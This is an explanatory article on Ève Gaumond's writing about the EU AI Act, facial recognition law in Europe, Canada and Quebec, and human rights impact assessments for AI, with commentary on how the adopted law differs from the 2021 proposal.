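# Ève Gaumond on AI regulation, facial recognition and elections

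## Ève Gaumond's work and the 2021 explainer on the EU's AI Act

Ève Gaumond is a Quebec lawyer and researcher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) law for both general readers and lawyers. Her articles cover the European Union's AI Act, facial recognition, AI's effects on human rights, and foreign interference in Canadian elections.

In 2021 Gaumond was a graduate student at Université Laval in Quebec City and an affiliate of OBVIA, Quebec's observatory on the societal impact of AI and digital technologies. *Eve Gaumond*, her contributor page at Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, lists her subject as the use of AI to improve access to judicial information. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's student directory also lists her as a research assistant at Laval. By October 2024 she had joined the Quebec Bar and was doing a doctorate in law at the Université de Montréal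 under Catherine Régis. A university profile from that month, also titled *Eve Gaumond*, describes her doctoral topic as responsible ways of using AI to prepare university students for problems such as climate change and the decline of democracy. According to the profile, she is also passionate about coaching sports and hopes to turn that passion into a career teaching law. A 2025 interview in National Magazine, *How prepared is Canada for foreign election interference*, still describes her as a lawyer and doctoral student.

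On 4 June 2021, Gaumond explained the EU's newly proposed AI Act to Lawfare's American readers in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gaumond, 2021). On 27 January 2023, she and Régis called for human rights impact assessments designed for AI in *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights* (Gaumond and Régis, 2023), also on Lawfare. That month they also wrote about the subject in *Assessing the impacts of AI on human rights* (Régis and Gaumond, 2023) for National Magazine, which the Canadian Bar Association publishes. Her opinion piece on Elon Musk and electoral law, *Forget about Musk’s citizenship, enforce the Canada Elections Act*, appeared in National Magazine in 2025.

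The 2021 article came out six weeks after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, and most of it explains the proposed text. Gaumond gives her own opinions at a few points, chiefly in a reply to critics of the law's breadth, in the pages on facial recognition and in a closing appeal to the United States.

### The proposal of April 2021

Gaumond first recounts the three years of preparation behind the proposal. In 2019, a group of experts advising the Commission wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. In February 2020, a Commission white paper announced that requirements derived from these principles would become binding law for high-risk AI. About 1,200 citizens, academics, governments, companies and other bodies then took part in a public consultation. According to Gaumond, their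 comments led the Commission to replace the sector-by-sector law it had contemplated with one that covers high-risk AI in all sectors, except for military uses and certain uses by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large databases for borders, policing and justice.

The Commission defined an "AI system" as software that generates outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, in pursuit of objectives set by humans, and that was built with a technique listed in Annex I. The Commission could amend this list as the technology changed. The list covered three families of technique: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation.

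Meeting the definition did not by itself create any duties. The proposal used risk-based regulation, in which duties increase with the danger posed by a use of AI, and the Commission drew its four risk levels as a pyramid. Minimal risk, at the base, covered every system that the proposal did not explicitly address, such as spam filters. Makers of these systems would only be encouraged to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. Limited-risk systems would be subject to a duty of disclosure, so people would have a right to know when they were talking to a chatbot. Gaumond calls this layer porous because a system subject to disclosure can also be high-risk. High-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets credit, could enter the market only if they met a set of requirements.

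Banned uses of AI were at the top of the pyramid. Gaumond's example is an inaudible sound played in a truck driver's cabin to keep the driver at the wheel for longer than is healthy or safe. The proposal also banned AI that exploits the weaknesses of children or disabled people in harmful ways, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by police in public places. The ban on social scoring seemed symbolic to her. She wrote that Western accounts had exaggerated what China's social credit system does, but that the EU was using the ban to state its own vision of AI.

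Most of the law's obligations applied to high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside assessment, such as a medical device, a machine or a toy, or if it was a stand-alone system used in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, border control and the courts. The Commission could amend this list too.

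Providers, the Act's word for those who develop a system and put it on the market, had to satisfy five groups of requirements:

- **Data:** the datasets had to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors, and providers had to look for bias and gaps in them.
- **Information:** users had to learn the system's purpose, capabilities and limits.
- **Human oversight:** a person had to be able to spot malfunctions, override a decision or stop the system. As Gaumond points out, this did not require the person to understand how the system had reached a particular result.
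- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the level had to suit the system's purpose, with a fallback plan in case of failure.
- **Records:** providers had to keep technical documentation, and the system had to log events automatically.

A provider who met the requirements could sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, the logo found on toys and appliances sold in Europe. Providers of most stand-alone systems assessed compliance themselves, but systems for remote biometric identification faced a stricter procedure. After the sale, providers had to monitor their systems for as long as these were in use.

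A company that broke a ban or the data requirements could face a fine of up to 30 million euros or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for other breaches was 20 million euros or 4%.

### Bayesian statistics and the breadth of the law

The third family in Annex I drew ridicule from some observers, who said that the EU was "proposing to regulate the use of Bayesian estimation", a mathematical method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Spam filters can use it. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that the word "prize" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail. Spam containing the word then makes up 10% of all mail, and other messages containing it make up 0.5%. The probability that a message with the word is spam is therefore 10 divided by 10.5, or about 95%. A law that counts this arithmetic as artificial intelligence looks as if it could cover almost any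 software that handles data.

Gaumond concedes that a broad definition can leave developers unsure how the law applies to them. But a technology can fall within the law's scope without attracting new obligations, because those depend on how it is used. A spam filter built on Bayesian statistics would have none. A Bayesian network that decides which emergency room patients see a doctor first may use the same mathematics, but it would probably have many obligations because an error can kill someone.

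This is a good answer to the charge that the EU was regulating mathematics, but it does less to reduce developers' uncertainty. A company still had to consult two lists, which the Commission could change, to work out whether its product was an AI system and, if so, which risk level applied.

Gaumond's article does not take up a deeper objection, that a law built on risk may protect rights less well than a law built on rights. The adopted Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. Whether someone's rights have been violated does not depend on that combination. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant has been wronged even if the software seldom errs and another flat is easy to find. A rights-based law would let the tenant demand a justification from whoever relied on the software.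 Under a risk-based law, the tenant's protection depends first on whether the legislature listed this use. If it did not, the system falls into the lowest risk category and the Act offers the tenant very little.

Under the adopted Act, a system that serves a listed area can still be left out of the high-risk category if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that judgment and register the system, but the company that profits from selling the system is still the first to judge its danger to other people's rights.

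The case for the risk-based method is that its duties on data, records and oversight apply before any harm occurs and do not depend on the victim discovering it. A right is of little use to people who cannot tell that anyone has infringed it. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives the example of a hiring decision: when nobody can find out why a system made a prediction, it is hard to establish whether an applicant was treated unfairly. The Act also leaves other law in place, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, which does give individuals rights. So the objection seems stronger for uses that the legislature left off the list than for those on it. During the negotiations, the legislators partly addressed the objection by adding more bans and requiring some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

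### The Brussels effect and the appeal to the United States

Gaumond argues that American readers should care about the European bill because of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who wrote a book on the effect, describes two ways it happened with the GDPR. Companies such as Google, Netflix and Airbnb adopted a single privacy policy for all their users and wrote it to European standards. Nearly 120 countries also passed privacy laws inspired by the European model.

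Gaumond defines the Brussels effect slightly differently, as the EU's attempt to apply its rules to foreigners through the extraterritorial reach of its laws. The proposed AI Act had such reach. It covered any provider selling AI systems in the EU, wherever the provider was based, and even providers and users abroad if someone used the system's output in the EU. But a law can bind foreign companies without its rules spreading to other markets. An American company could obey the Act in Europe and sell a different product at home. Whether companies do this depends on the cost of maintaining two versions, and a separate hiring tool for Europe may be easier to maintain than a separate privacy policy for a global network. The record of the GDPR therefore supports her prediction only in part.

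Gaumond also thought tiers of risk might become the international norm because they appeared in the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill in the US Congress, and in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. But she agreed with the commentators Mark MacCarthy and Kenneth Propp that the United States would not copy the EU's assessments before sale and monitoring afterwards.

Gaumond concluded that the rest of the world should not let Europe write the rules for technology alone. The bill still faced years of negotiation, and in December 2020 the EU had proposed to the incoming Biden administration that the EU and the United States "start acting together on AI". Gaumond urged the United States to accept and to help Europe reach a balanced and nuanced law.

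Gaumond's argument is appealing because people who will have to live under rules should have some say in them, but she names no way for Americans to get that say besides the EU's invitation. The United States has no vote in the European Parliament or in the Council, where the member governments sit. She also does not say which provisions an American contribution should change. This matters because she describes the American tradition as hands-off, and a government with that outlook could as easily have pressed for weaker duties as for better ones. Setting standards among governments may have been more practical. Gaumond notes that the proposal's definition of an AI system drew heavily on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Canada.

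### The proposal and the law in force

Of everything in Gaumond's account, the definition of an AI system changed the most. The adopted text drops the proposal's Annex I and its list of techniques. As the European Commission reproduces it, the new definition covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The definition now depends on whether a system can infer rather than how it was built. The system's objectives may be implicit, and humans no longer need to define them.

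The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025) explain how it reads these words. An AI system must be able to infer, but it does not have to adapt. Software that only executes rules written by people is excluded. A spam filter trained on messages that people have labelled is an AI system but has no high-risk duties, so half of Gaumond's example still holds. The guidelines also partly meet the critics' objections by excluding systems that serve to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression. This distinction is hard to maintain, because logistic regression is a common way to build a spam filter. The guidelines reduce the uncertainty that Gaumond conceded in 2021, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning.

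The list of bans has also grown, and the European Commission now counts nine. Gaumond reported that many observers wanted to ban emotion recognition, which they believed was based on flawed science, while the proposal required only disclosure. The adopted Act bans it in workplaces and educational institutions.

The 2021 article does not cover one large part of the law, a chapter on general-purpose AI models that Parliament and the Council added to the Commission's proposal. These models include the large language models behind chatbots. The Act regulates them by capability, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, whereas the pyramid sorts systems by use. A model that can draft a poem or screen job applicants has no single use by which to rank it. In reply to the Bayesian objection, Gaumond argued that duties depend on a system's use and never on its technique, which was true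 of the proposal but is no longer true of the whole law.

The maximum fine has risen for banned practices and fallen for faulty data practices, which are no longer in the same top tier. Under Article 99, in *Chapter XII* of the Act, the maximum for a banned practice is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is 15 million euros or 3%, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), and the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same figures for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of one billion euros, the maximum fine has risen from 60 to 70 million euros for a banned practice and fallen from 60 to 30 million for bad training data.

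Gaumond expected the institutions to need at least two to three years to agree on a text, and the law to start applying two years after that. The first forecast was right, as negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, two and a half years after the article, and the Council gave its final approval in May 2024. The Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026, a little over two years after that approval and close to the second forecast. That forecast was wrong for the high-risk rules, which start to apply only in December 2027. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and counts from 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force.

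| Date | Rules that begin to apply | Time after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans | 6 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 1 year |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; start of enforcement | 2 years |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 years 4 months |
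| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 3 years 4 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 4 years |

The last two dates are new. Stand-alone high-risk systems were to come under the law on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed this by sixteen months, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards matter because of the self-assessment that Gaumond described. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but without a standard it has to guess what "representative" data or a suitable level of accuracy means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026,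 the European Parliament notes, they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Besides postponing the requirements, the legislators narrowed the notion of a safety component, so that AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not make it high-risk. They also softened a duty to train staff in AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks that the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Rights advocates, by contrast, want more people protected, and sooner. The delay also postpones any test of Gaumond's prediction about the Brussels effect. Companies do not have to meet the high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems in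 Europe until December 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether they will adopt them elsewhere.

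## Facial recognition in Europe, Canada and Quebec

Gaumond's sharpest criticism of the AI Act proposal concerned facial recognition. The technology converts a face into numbers and compares them with stored ones. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one record, whereas remote biometric identification compares a passer-by's face, voice or gait with a whole database, often without their knowledge.

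### The compromise of 2021

While drafting its white paper of February 2020, the European Commission considered a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public places. Gaumond reports that it dropped the idea and called for a European debate on which circumstances, if any, might justify such use. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark answered that important reasons of public security might justify it under strict legal conditions. Most members of the public who replied to the online survey wanted a ban in public spaces, as did prominent people in civil society, universities and politics.

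The Commission's compromise built on existing law. The GDPR already prohibited using biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as consent and substantial public interest, and a separate EU directive restricted police use of such data. The proposal added two sets of rules. The first classified all remote biometric identification systems as high-risk, whether companies or public bodies used them, and required their providers to bring in an outside assessor or follow official European standards.

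The second layer banned police from identifying people in real time in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police could search for particular people, such as missing children. They could act against a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or against a terrorist attack. They could also look for the perpetrators or suspects of 32 types of offence. Police needed authorisation from a court or an independent authority before each use, but in an emergency they could request it during or after the use.

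Gaumond wrote that "these narrowly defined exceptions cover a rather broad range of situations". The 32 offences range from environmental and computer-related crime to human trafficking, terrorism and rape. The list comes from the EU's law on arrest warrants, where it is used to decide when countries should hand suspects over to one another, so it is a poor guide to when police may scan a crowd.

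In her view, the compromise made it harder for the EU to claim to be the champion of fundamental rights in AI. She cited the policy analyst Daniel Leufer, who rejected the idea that only the EU was regulating risky AI. Portland, Boston and San Francisco had already banned their own departments from using facial recognition in public places.

Those bans show that a government can forbid the technology outright, but they cover less than the comparison suggests. Local rules in the United States do not bind federal authorities, and some places have since rolled theirs back, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*. *Cadre juridique applicable à l'utilisation de la reconnaissance faciale*, a 2020 survey for OBVIA by Castets-Renard, Guiraud and Avril-Gagnon, found that most American laws on the subject regulate police use and few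 prohibit it. The AI Act binds police in 27 countries, so its partial ban may apply to more officers than a complete ban in three cities.

The governments that wanted exceptions also had a serious case. Suppose someone has abducted a child, and police have a photograph and access to the cameras in every railway station in the city. Software can check each passing face within seconds, which no team of officers could do, but a complete ban would stop police from using it. Castets-Renard and colleagues list other benefits that supporters claim, such as helping to solve violent street crimes and detecting terrorists in a stadium crowd. Supporters can add that judges already decide when police may search a home or tap a telephone, and could weigh a face search in the same way.

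### Article 5 as adopted

Members of the European Parliament wanted to ban all remote biometric identification, and the European data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, asked for a moratorium in public spaces. The final text of *Article 5* adopts neither proposal. It keeps the ban on real-time police use and the three exceptions, which police may rely on only when "strictly necessary".

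The list of offences, however, has halved. Annex II of the Act names 16, including terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping. It no longer includes computer-related crime, one of Gaumond's examples, but still includes environmental crime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 5*, the offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, up from three in the proposal.

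The exception for terrorism, by contrast, has become broader. Police may now act on a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of an attack, and a threat can be foreseeable long before it is imminent. A police force could plausibly argue that any large sporting event or summit faces such a threat.

The Act still requires prior authorisation, with a firmer deadline for urgent cases. Police may then start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. Police can use the exceptions only in a country that has passed a law allowing it, and that law may allow less than the Act does. Gaumond's judgment therefore fits the adopted text less well than it fitted the proposal, though the exceptions are still far from trivial.

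Most identification takes place outside the ban. The current text of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "real-time" to include short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Searching last week's footage falls under the high-risk rules instead, as does a shop's own system for recognising its customers. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

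The high-risk rules, the first layer of the 2021 compromise, have been postponed for these systems until December 2027. Until then, a European shop that scans faces must comply with the GDPR but not with the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, records or human oversight.

The legislators also added bans that the Commission had not proposed. One covers the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, according to Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025). Another forbids systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, but it allows police to categorise such data. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) partly credits the EU's data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now for the Act's protection of rights.

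The ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools has an exception for medical or safety purposes. Elsewhere the technology is legal. Gaumond noted in 2021 that the proposed Act would always require anyone using emotion recognition to disclose it, even in police work. The final Act weakens this protection by exempting systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

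Nobody yet knows how well these bans work. About a year after the first of them began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list of bans, but also that they had little practical experience to judge it by.

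### Clearview AI and the federal debate in Canada

Gaumond does not appear to have published anything on Canadian or Quebec rules for facial recognition, so what follows describes the law rather than her interpretation of it.

Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than three billion images from websites without asking the people in them. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns matching faces with links to the pages they came from. In February 2021, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the privacy regulators of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law. Four months later, the Office's report *Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the Way Forward* (2021) examined one of Clearview's customers, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

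The RCMP had bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 and opened 17 free trial accounts. In January 2020, it told the commissioner that it did not use Clearview. It corrected this only after the media reported the theft of Clearview's client list. It then said it used the software mainly to find and rescue child victims of online sexual abuse. Of the 78 uses it reported, 19 were to identify victims, 14 were to locate suspects and 45 were tests.

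Clearview's records showed 521 searches. Only 33 of them, about 6%, came from the accounts for identifying victims, and the commissioner concluded that the RCMP had not accounted for about 85% of the total. The RCMP replied that one "use" could involve several searches for the same person, and that the child exploitation unit had made far more than 33 searches. It did not explain in either reply what the remaining searches were for.

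The legal finding rests on section 4 of the federal Privacy Act, which lets a government institution collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of its programs or activities. The commissioner reasoned that a police program must be lawful, and that it is unlawful to buy information from a company that collected it unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that section 4 does not expressly require police to check whether a supplier has complied with the law, and that they lack the expertise to do so. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that the images were publicly available. The RCMP still accepted the commissioner's recommendations on training and controls, and the commissioner asked Parliament to amend the Act to require such checks.

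Canada's privacy regulators published draft guidance for police along with the finding. They told police to have a specific, evidence-based reason for using facial recognition and not to rely on public safety in general. OBVIA's *Comments on the Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies*, by three researchers other than Gaumond, responded that privacy law alone could not deal with error, discrimination and mass surveillance.

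The finding also prompted a parliamentary inquiry. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics heard 33 witnesses and made 19 recommendations in *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It asked the government to amend section 4 as the commissioner wanted, to prohibit mass surveillance, and to stop anyone from filling face databases with pictures taken from the internet or public spaces.

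Its best-known recommendation was a federal moratorium on the use of facial recognition by police and industry, except where the user had consulted the privacy commissioner or obtained a court's authorisation. Consultation is a weaker check than the European one, since a police force can consult the commissioner and then ignore the advice. A coalition of civil liberties groups backed the moratorium and wanted it to cover intelligence and border agencies too, according to ICLMG's *Parliamentary report demonstrates urgent need to rein in facial recognition*. The committee's recommendations did not bind the government, and Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, never passed.

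### Quebec's consent rule and the Metro decision

Quebec has had a law on biometrics for much longer. Under its information technology statute, an organisation must declare a biometric database to the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, at least 60 days before putting it into service. The regulator can then forbid the database or order its destruction. Under Article 44, nobody may require a person's identity to be verified or confirmed biometrically without that person's express consent. The regulator received 124 declarations in 2023–2024, 59% more than a year earlier, according to the law firm Langlois' article *Use of biometric data* (2025).

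One of the next declarations came from Metro, which owns about 1,000 food stores and 640 pharmacies in Quebec and Ontario. In September 2024 the company announced a pilot against shoplifting and fraud in some of its stores. Cameras at the doors would capture every face, and software would compare each one with images of adults Metro had recorded in earlier incidents involving the police. A match would alert the store's managers. Metro planned to test two systems, one of which measured 56 points on the face. The company agreed to delay the pilot while the regulator investigated.

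Metro did not intend to ask anyone for consent, and it gave three reasons why it did not have to:

- Picking a known shoplifter out of a crowd is *identification*, whereas Article 44 mentions only *verification* and *confirmation* of identity.
- The article applies only if the capture of biometric data and the check of identity happen together. Metro's software would capture the data at one stage and compare it at a later one.
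- Quebec's private sector privacy law lets a company reuse information it already holds to prevent fraud, and Metro already held the camera footage.

The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025) rejected all three arguments on 18 February 2025. It read Article 44 broadly because privacy statutes have quasi-constitutional status in Canada. It reasoned that identity is whatever distinguishes one person from others, and that checking whether a customer belongs to a group of suspects verifies part of that identity. If each stage of the process counted separately, it found, the article would not cover fingerprint locks or biometric time clocks either, and would serve no purpose. It rejected the third argument because a picture of a face and the measurements extracted from it are separate collections of information.

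The regulator also found that Metro was requiring the check, since customers could avoid it only by staying out of the store, as Metro had conceded. The regulator prohibited Metro from putting the database into service. It left to a second phase the question of whether the collection was necessary. It had earlier warned that a list based on police interventions, without convictions, might infringe the presumption of innocence.

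Metro's first argument is better than the result suggests, because the AI Act draws the same distinction. It uses "verification" for comparing one person with one record and "identification" for searching a database. The regulator's stronger argument rests on the article's purpose. On Metro's reading, a shop would need consent to check a willing customer's fingerprint but could secretly scan everyone who walked in.

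In practice, the consent rule nearly bans this kind of store surveillance. A shoplifter will not agree to join the database, as Metro's representative recognised, and the store would also need every other customer's consent. The AI Act contains no such ban for shops. The Metro decision does not settle what Quebec's police may do. In June 2020, the provincial force, the Sûreté du Québec, signed a contract for software that compares images of suspects with tens of thousands of mugshots. Castets-Renard and colleagues found that no Quebec law specifically regulated such use.

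### Whether exceptions can stay narrow

Gaumond's criticism of the European exceptions leaves open whether better-drafted ones would be enough or only a ban or moratorium would work. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association takes the second view, maintaining in its *Consultation response* (2021) that no technical or legal framework could remove the threat from facial recognition deployed widely in public. The United Nations human rights office asked for a moratorium on remote biometrics in public spaces the same year, according to Biometric Update's *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public*.

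The best argument for this view is that the software has to scan every face to find one, even if an exception limits whom the police may look for. Once a city has cameras and software for finding missing children, adding another category of person takes only a change to the database. More accurate software would reduce wrongful matches, which studies have found to be more common for women and people with darker skin, but it would not reassure someone who stays away from a protest for fear of being recognised.

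The RCMP's use of Clearview seems to confirm the worry, since the force cited child rescue as its reason but could not explain most of its searches. However, no judge had to approve those searches, and the RCMP had no system for tracking them. The case is therefore good evidence against trusting police to limit themselves, but weaker evidence against a rule requiring outside approval.

Quebec provides some evidence that outside approval can work. According to Langlois, by January 2025 the regulator had found a biometric system necessary in only one decision. That case involved a grocer who had already dismissed employees for time theft and had tried to find alternatives. The regulator turned down a printing company that wanted facial recognition at its doors, even though the employees had consented, because the company could not show that anyone had copied an access card. Langlois thinks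 this is too strict, and asks whether a site storing radioactive metal would have to suffer a break-in first. But a regulator faces far less pressure when refusing a printing company than a judge does when police ask for help finding a missing child.

Legislators can also repeal a ban after an attack, and bans in some American cities have not lasted. The AI Act may eventually provide better evidence, because countries that use its exceptions must report each year how many authorisations police requested and how the authorities decided. A long run of approvals with hardly any refusals would suggest that Gaumond's doubts were justified.

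## Human rights assessments and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The fear that cameras will keep people away from protests concerns freedom of assembly as much as privacy. In a January 2023 Lawfare article, Gaumond and Régis argue that people who build and regulate AI tend to consider only privacy and discrimination. Violations of those two rights are easier to picture than the ways software might discourage someone from speaking or joining a group.

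They saw some progress. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper from October 2022, also covered unsafe systems and the right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU's proposed AI Act promised to promote nine rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights. But they thought such promises would change little until there was a standard way to assess how a given system affects people's rights.

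### Effects on speech and association

Their first example is content moderation. During the coronavirus pandemic, YouTube replaced many of its human moderators with software, and the rate of wrongful removals doubled. After a few months, it rehired some of the moderators. Software is also bad at recognising jokes. Twitter once banned Kate Klonick, an expert on content moderation, for a post containing the words "I will kill you". She was quoting a comic exchange between a writer and her husband, who was about to take food away from her.

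Hiring software can affect people who never post anything offensive. A company called Good Egg searches candidates' social media for slurs, obscene language, racy images and mentions of drugs or self-harm. A similar system flagged an employee for sexism because she "liked" a post containing a vulgar slang term for self-confidence. People who expect such checks have a reason to say less online and to stay away from protests, where a stranger might photograph them and post the picture.

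Monitoring is more direct on some American campuses, where Navigate360 scans social media and location data for signs of violence or suicide. Journalists found that the company had told universities its technology could help "forestall potential volatile protests/demonstrations", which it denies. University administrators used its reports to arrange surveillance of protests, including some about abortion. Students who had criticised the administration at one North Carolina university also came under surveillance.

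The evidence for these effects is uneven. YouTube's error rate was measured, but the article gives no figures on how many people censor themselves because of hiring software. The article also cites the First Amendment but gives little attention to the fact that it restrains American governments and public universities, not private companies, so YouTube can delete a lawful video without violating it. This makes an assessment more useful, since a court may never review the removals, but the company may have no legal duty to fix the problems the assessment finds.

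Gaumond and Régis insist on counting benefits as well. Software that books appointments and takes notes could give doctors more time with patients. Other systems could help hospitals choose the right dose of antibiotics or find new drugs, which would serve the rights to life and health. Translation tools could open up courses to students who do not speak the language, although they cite a Council of Europe report that found that talk of AI in education tends to be exaggerated. Moderation software that wrongly deletes jokes can infringe users' freedom of expression, but it also protects workers' right to safe working conditions by sparing them from viewing images of murder and child abuse, which can cause post-traumatic stress.

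### What an assessment should examine

The authors propose human rights impact assessments as a remedy. These are structured studies of how a project affects people's rights, done while its owners can still change or drop it. The authors compare them to environmental impact statements. Interest in the idea grew after 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed principles under which businesses should check that they are not infringing human rights.

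Human rights assessment methods designed for a clothing company, for example, do not suit software. In 2018, Facebook hired consultants to assess its role in human rights abuses in Myanmar, where the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, faced deadly repression. The consultants examined Facebook's moderation policies but not how its news feed algorithm had contributed to the violence, and academics considered the assessment a failure. Even if a platform strictly bans incitement, its ranking software can spread inflammatory posts, which a review of its policies would not reveal.

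Gaumond and Régis conclude that an assessment must examine the algorithm's technical components and that developers should repeat it throughout the system's life, from the first design to after release. They recommend two existing methods, one by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero and one that four scholars at Utrecht University developed for the Dutch interior ministry.

The Dutch method covers more than a hundred rights and sub-rights. Freedom of expression alone includes press freedom, academic freedom and whistleblowing. The method also proposes about 20 ways to prevent or reduce harm, and explains how to involve different disciplines and the communities affected. The Netherlands had recently faced a scandal over an algorithm that treated low-income families and parents with dual nationality as more likely to commit fraud. The authorities falsely accused families of childcare benefits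 fraud and wrongfully took some children from their parents.

In April 2022, the Dutch Parliament adopted a motion to make human rights assessments mandatory for public institutions that use AI. In their National Magazine article, Régis and Gaumond write that Dutch agencies must now carry out these assessments, which overstates the motion. It puts political pressure on the government but does not bind agencies as a statute would.

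The National Magazine article applies the idea to a case in Quebec. The Val-des-Cerfs school district had used an algorithm to predict which children were likely to drop out, and the provincial government hoped to extend it across the province. The algorithm used facts such as the distance from home to school and how often the family had moved. Quebec's privacy regulator found that the district had not properly informed parents or adequately secured the data. The regulator recommended a privacy impact assessment at each later phase.

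Régis and Gaumond considered this too narrow. A privacy assessment looks for risks such as identity theft and harassment, but a parent may worry more that the school will put their child in a class of expected dropouts. Dropout predictions also tend to overestimate the risk for some groups and underestimate it for others. Régis and Gaumond cite the United Kingdom, where in 2020 an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had predicted for cancelled exams. The algorithm was much more likely to downgrade pupils at state schools than those at fee-paying schools, and the government abandoned it after an outcry.

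As a quick repair, they suggested that the regulator add a section on discrimination to its guide to privacy assessments, which were to become compulsory in Quebec in September 2023. In the longer term they wanted a Quebec version of the Dutch method, which includes a test with roughly these questions:

- Does the algorithm infringe any fundamental rights, and how seriously?
- What is its purpose, and is it the best way to achieve it?
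- Would a solution without an algorithm work just as well?
- Do its benefits outweigh its negative effects on rights?

Canadian lawyers already know this kind of reasoning, because courts use a similar test to decide whether a government can justify limiting a right. In the Quebec case, the district would have to ask whether software predicts which students will drop out much better than people do, and whether the benefit of using a child's address justifies the intrusion. The assessment might also stop the district from later using the system to monitor teachers.

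### The risk of box-ticking

Assessments can turn into paperwork, because the organisation that fills in the form usually wants the project to go ahead. Gaumond and Régis saw this danger in a questionnaire that the US government released for its agencies in 2022. Agencies were to "outline potential impacts or risks" in their own words, which makes it easy to answer that there are none. Gaumond and Régis warned of a "performative assessment" and noted that it was unclear whether any agency had used the form.

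*Human rights impact assessments for AI* (Access Now, 2022) pointed out that "algorithmic impact assessment" had no clear definition. This makes evasion easier, because an organisation can choose a version that requires little of it.

The paper proposes asking better questions and giving them the force of law. Specific questions help. An agency that must state how often its system is wrong cannot reply with a general assurance, and a form that asked for every input to the Dutch fraud algorithm would have disclosed its use of dual nationality. But the paper gives less attention to who checks the answers. Its comparison with environmental law is also limited, because the American statute it praises makes agencies study environmental damage but does not forbid them to cause it. In the Metro case, the company had a reason for each step of its plan, and the database stayed out of service only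 because a regulator could prohibit it.

Even an honest assessor faces hard choices. *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, by Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, draws on pilots of such assessments and places trade-offs at the centre of the debate about AI. An agency can be required to describe a trade-off on a form, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Washington, Brussels and Article 27

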